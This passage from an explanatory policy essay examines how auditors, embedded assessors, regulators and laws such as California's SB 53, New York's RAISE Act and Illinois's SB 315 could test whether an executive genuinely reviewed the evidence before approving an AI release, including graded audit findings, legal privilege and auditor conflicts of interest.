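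An auditor of sign-offs would need at least level 2, the first level at which decision records are available. But in the sample conclusion that Brundage and colleagues give for that level, the auditor has "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". The vice-president who signed six minutes after receiving a ninety-page report had also followed her company's release gate. A level 2 team could have all the access it needed to test her review and still report only that she had followed the rules, so whoever commissions the audit has to ask for the review to be tested as well.

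The levels mainly rank how hard it would be for a company to deceive the auditor about its models and computers. At level 4, tamper-evident logs might prove that the company had done no secret training, but they wouldn't show whether an executive understood a table of results. An auditor who spent three weeks on one sign-off, with the packet, the logs and a long interview, could learn more about the approver's review than a level 2 team that spent six months on the whole company.

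Brundage and colleagues also warn auditors not to judge a company by its most visible or best-behaved system. A company may likewise offer the auditor the sign-off for its most carefully approved release, even though it put an internal tool with wider permissions into use after a short exchange of messages. The auditor should ask for a complete list of releases and internal deployments and choose which sign-offs to audit herself.

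### Assessors who work inside the company

An embedded assessor is independent of the developer but works inside it, usually in its offices, with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early attempts. One was METR's three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring. In the other, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They couldn't query the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded assessors, and Anthropic's has promised an ongoing arrangement.

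Charnock and colleagues want assessors to begin with how a company monitors and restricts its internal AI agents, and whether its models are aligned. This initial scope doesn't include release approvals, though Charnock and colleagues want it to widen later. They also recommend giving assessors the same access as employees who assess similar risks, or as senior alignment researchers. That should be enough to read transcripts and find a caveat that somebody dropped. But a safety researcher probably can't open the chief executive's calendar or read the minutes of leadership meetings. An agreement meant to cover sign-offs should therefore explicitly include the packet, the approver's access log, the minutes and an interview with the approver.

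Working on site helps assessors most with approvals that leave few records. An assessor may hear that a release is settled before the approver has opened the packet, which an auditor who arrives a year later may never learn. But an assessor who has worked alongside the evaluators for a year may be reluctant to criticise them, so the organisation that employs the assessors should rotate them.

### Regulators and public audit offices

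An investigating regulator may be able to demand documents and testimony, but the newer American laws mostly provide for summaries. An attorney general or private litigant who sues a developer can seek documents and testimony through the court. In Elon Musk's lawsuit, for example, Sutskever and Murati testified under oath about OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board.

A public audit office checks how a government spends money and runs its programmes, and it can usually require departments to hand over files and explain their actions. If a ministry uses an AI system to select benefit claims for investigation, the office could identify and interview the official who approved the system. It would normally have no right to see the developer's evidence unless the purchase contract granted one. The office might therefore find that the official had read the supplier's summary carefully, but that nobody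 in government had seen the test results behind it.

### What the law requires in late 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. According to Stelling and colleagues, the state can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A company may have broken the law if it committed in its framework to having the chief executive read the full reports before a release, and she didn't. Almost any approval would comply if the company committed only to having leadership consider the risks. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the California and New York laws as generally relying on developers to assess themselves and disclose the results, so no outside auditor routinely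 checks the approver's review.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (WXXI News, 2026). It covers safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protection (Mondaq, *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, 2026). None of these requires an audit of a sign-off, but whistleblower protection could help a colleague who knows that the approver never opened the packet to come forward.

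Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, is the first of the three states' laws to require an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the law's text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, this requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10^26 operations to train. From 2028, such a developer must publish a framework describing, among other things, how it handles "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy". It must comply with the framework and hire a third party every year to audit its compliance.

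This comes close to requiring an audit of the approver's review. But the developer writes the framework, and what the auditor can test depends on what the developer commits to in it. If the framework names an executive who must read the full reports and write down the worst result, the auditor can check whether she did. If it only requires that "senior leadership reviews relevant findings", an approval signed after six minutes might pass.

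The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". On that basis, an auditor could reasonably examine whether the approver was able to refuse a release. The Act requires the audit to be consistent with generally accepted auditing standards but doesn't specify which ones. If the standards for financial auditors apply, a signature alone won't be enough to show that the approver reviewed the evidence.

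The Act gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit but doesn't mention interviews, so the auditor should put the right to question the approver in the contract. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send one to the state. If officials ask to see the report, the developer may also redact the version they see.

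Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that only the state's attorney general can enforce the bill's civil penalties of up to $3 million per violation. A $3 million penalty is about 0.6 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered.

California has since passed two laws about auditors. Under AB 1405, the state must open a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date unregistered people can't sell or conduct the audits the law covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors must meet independence standards and sign a statement that they followed the law. CIO Dive reports that the governor signed AB 1405 together with SB 813, which sets out how outside organisations can verify that AI systems comply with state law. The registry will help a board check an auditor's background, but AB 1405 doesn't require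 developers to commission audits of their sign-offs.

According to Gomez and colleagues, companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must decide who is responsible for assessing whether their risk management works, and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Each company can choose insiders or outsiders to do the assessment. Because the commitment is about whether the process is adequate, a company could meet it without testing any one approver's review, though a board could ask for that. The code also provides for independent outside evaluators, according to Charnock and colleagues, but their job is to test models.

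Donald Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. An auditor appointed under it might examine an approver's review, but the AP article describes no requirement to do so.

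### Findings an auditor can defend

Auditors with the same access can reach findings of very different strength, depending on what the evidence supports. Below are the possible findings for the coding assistant's release, from weakest to strongest, each with the minimum evidence it needs and suitable wording.

1. A signature exists. The auditor needs the original record, showing who approved which version and when. "The vice-president approved version 3.2 on 14 May. We did not test what she reviewed beforehand."
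2. The evidence reached her. The auditor also needs the packet as it stood then, and proof that it arrived before she committed to the release. "The packet was in her account from 11 May. We cannot say whether she read it."
3. She engaged with part of it. This takes at least one reliable trace connected to the content, such as a specific question in her own words. "On 12 May she asked why there were so few backup tests. We did not establish whether she knew the other results."
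4. She reviewed the evidence. The auditor needs at least two kinds of evidence from different sources, such as briefing notes and the approver's unprompted account, that she knew the main results and weaknesses in time. There should also be some sign that she was willing to refuse. "In our opinion, she knew the main results and their known weaknesses before she decided, and considered them while she was still willing to refuse."
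5. She reviewed sufficient evidence. Somebody must have been answerable for each evaluation, the tested version must match the released one, and a specialist must have checked the scoring and the judgements that she delegated. "The tests covered the risks set out in the commissioning note, and our specialist considered them adequate for the approved uses."
6. She reviewed sufficient evidence and could have refused. The auditor also needs evidence that she could get more tests or data, and that a refusal would have held. "We believe that the company would have delayed the release if she had refused, because it did so twice last year at her request. We express no opinion on whether the assistant is safe."

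Whether the company followed its procedure belongs in a separate finding.

An auditor needs more than a lack of records to report that the approver didn't review the evidence. It might be enough that the packet reached her six minutes before she signed, and that the auditor searched her calendar and email, interviewed the evaluators, and found no sign of an earlier draft or briefing. If the company kept no access log and the approver has since left, the auditor should write "We could not determine whether she reviewed the evidence" and give the reason. Readers may take that as a pass unless the auditor adds that a better record would have settled the question.

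Auditors should be wary of writing that they "found no evidence" of a problem without saying how long they worked and what access they had. "We found no evidence that the vice-president failed to review the packet" would be true even if the auditor had never asked for the log. Brundage and colleagues include both details before the phrase in their example of a level 1 conclusion.

An audit conclusion can go out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose that each conclusion list the conditions it depends on and lapse when they change. A finding about a sign-off in May will remain true of that sign-off, but the company shouldn't cite it to support a release in September, because a different executive may have approved a different model.

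### Privilege, secrecy, fees and expertise

American law generally protects a company's confidential communications with its lawyers when it is seeking legal advice. This protection can cover a lawyer's email about a release, but not underlying facts such as when the vice-president opened the packet. If OpenAI's lawyers did clear GPT-4 Turbo to bypass the Deployment Safety Board, the company could try to withhold the email that would prove it. Showing such an email to an outside auditor can end its protection, so a company may refuse even when the contents are harmless.

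The best way to prevent legal privilege from blocking an audit is to keep legal advice out of the sign-off record. The company records each approval or exemption as a business decision and stores the lawyers' reasoning elsewhere. It also gives the auditor a list of withheld documents, with their dates, authors and subjects. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification. A genuine claim of privilege is such a justification, so the auditor should report the gap in the evidence without drawing that inference.

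Trade secrets are a smaller problem for an audit of a sign-off than for an audit of a model, because records of when a packet arrived and what an executive asked rarely reveal how the company trained its models. For material that is sensitive, Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises, or that only a few of them see the most sensitive parts. The board would receive the full report and the public a redacted one. Charnock and colleagues would let a developer redact sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and would have the assessor state whether any redaction affects the conclusions.

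These precautions can make it harder to check the audit itself. The Illinois General Assembly allows developers to restrict auditors' note-taking and copying, while Brundage and colleagues want the work documented well enough for another auditor to repeat it. The auditor could satisfy both by leaving complete working papers in sealed storage at the developer and keeping a hash of them so that any later changes can be detected.

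Conflicts of interest over payment are harder to prevent. In Illinois, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who will want to be hired again the next year. California's limits on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit seem to have become weaker during drafting. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from working for a company until 12 months after auditing it, but the final digest published by CalMatters mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting a job there during the audit.

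Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the audited company to pay for audits at levels 3 and 4, and hope for progress towards alternative payment models by the end of 2026. Until then, a committee of the board could appoint the auditor for a fixed term of several years and publish its reasons if it dismisses the auditor early. The approver should have no say in appointing or dismissing the auditor.

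Another safeguard is to limit how much of an audit firm's income comes from one client. Other fields typically set the limit at 10 or 15 per cent. A firm that charges $1 million for a level 2 audit would need a total annual income of at least $10 million to stay within the lower limit, or about $6.7 million to stay within the higher one. Large accounting firms can easily meet either limit, but many small specialist firms can't, and they may be the ones that understand the evaluations.

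People disagree about whether there are enough competent auditors. Citizen Portal reported that a witness for the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 premature at a hearing, saying the field lacks objective standards for judging auditors. Rewind 93.5 reported that Representative Didech, the House sponsor of the Illinois law, told reporters that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. Both could be right, because the firms may have capable people but no agreed way to prove it.

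The usual proposal is a lead auditor who takes responsibility for the whole audit and hires specialists for the parts she can't judge. This suits a sign-off well, because an accountant can test whether a manager reviewed a report and an AI specialist can judge the report's quality. Recent employees of AI companies could help with narrow technical questions as long as they don't lead the audit. The lead auditor might lend her name to work she didn't supervise. Brundage and colleagues suggest requiring her signature as one safeguard, but someone may then need to check what she reviewed before signing.

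### Better decisions or more paperwork

The main argument for auditing sign-offs is that an approver who expects to be asked about the worst result has a reason to find out what it was. Supporters also point to financial audits. The head of the Transparency Coalition told Californian legislators that "businesses would not work without audited financial statements", Citizen Portal reported. Anthropic improved a risk report after METR's comments, which is evidence that outside review can improve the documents an approver receives, but it doesn't establish that the approver reads them more carefully.

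The main objection is that auditors tend to examine whatever is easiest. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this danger in their proposal. If auditors mainly check timestamps and minutes, approvers will produce those, and the sign-off could become mere paperwork, as the Nimrod's safety case did.

Auditing a company against its own framework could lead it to weaken that framework. Under the Illinois law, a company that promises very little is almost certain to comply, while an auditor could fault one that promises a thorough review by a named executive. Stelling and colleagues had already found some commitments becoming weaker between versions without a clear justification. Legislators could remove the incentive by requiring every framework to contain certain minimum commitments, such as a named approver and a short note in the approver's own words before each release.

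An audit costs little compared with the accidents it is meant to prevent. One threshold for a catastrophic risk in the Illinois law is more than $1 billion in damage. A $1 million audit would be worth its fee if it reduced the probability of a billion-dollar accident by 0.1 percentage points. But nobody knows whether it would, and the calculation leaves out the time evaluators must spend answering the auditor's questions while they are testing the next model.

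No published audit appears to have directly tested whether the approver of an AI release had reviewed the evidence. METR's reviews of Anthropic examined the company's arguments about risk, and the embedded assessments examined monitoring and an incident. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was providing assurance about AI companies' governance or their compliance with their own safety frameworks. A company's internal auditors may have tested a sign-off without publishing the result.

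The case for these audits rests on mixed experience in other fields. Thorough audits of one or two important sign-offs a year, chosen by the auditor, seem more likely to improve decisions than a light check of every approval, because approvers who can't predict which release the auditor will choose have to take all of them seriously.

To test whether the audits help, a company could give its approvers practice packets with planted errors before the first audit and again a year later. Several companies would have to pool their results, because one company's approvers would probably see too few packets to rule out chance.
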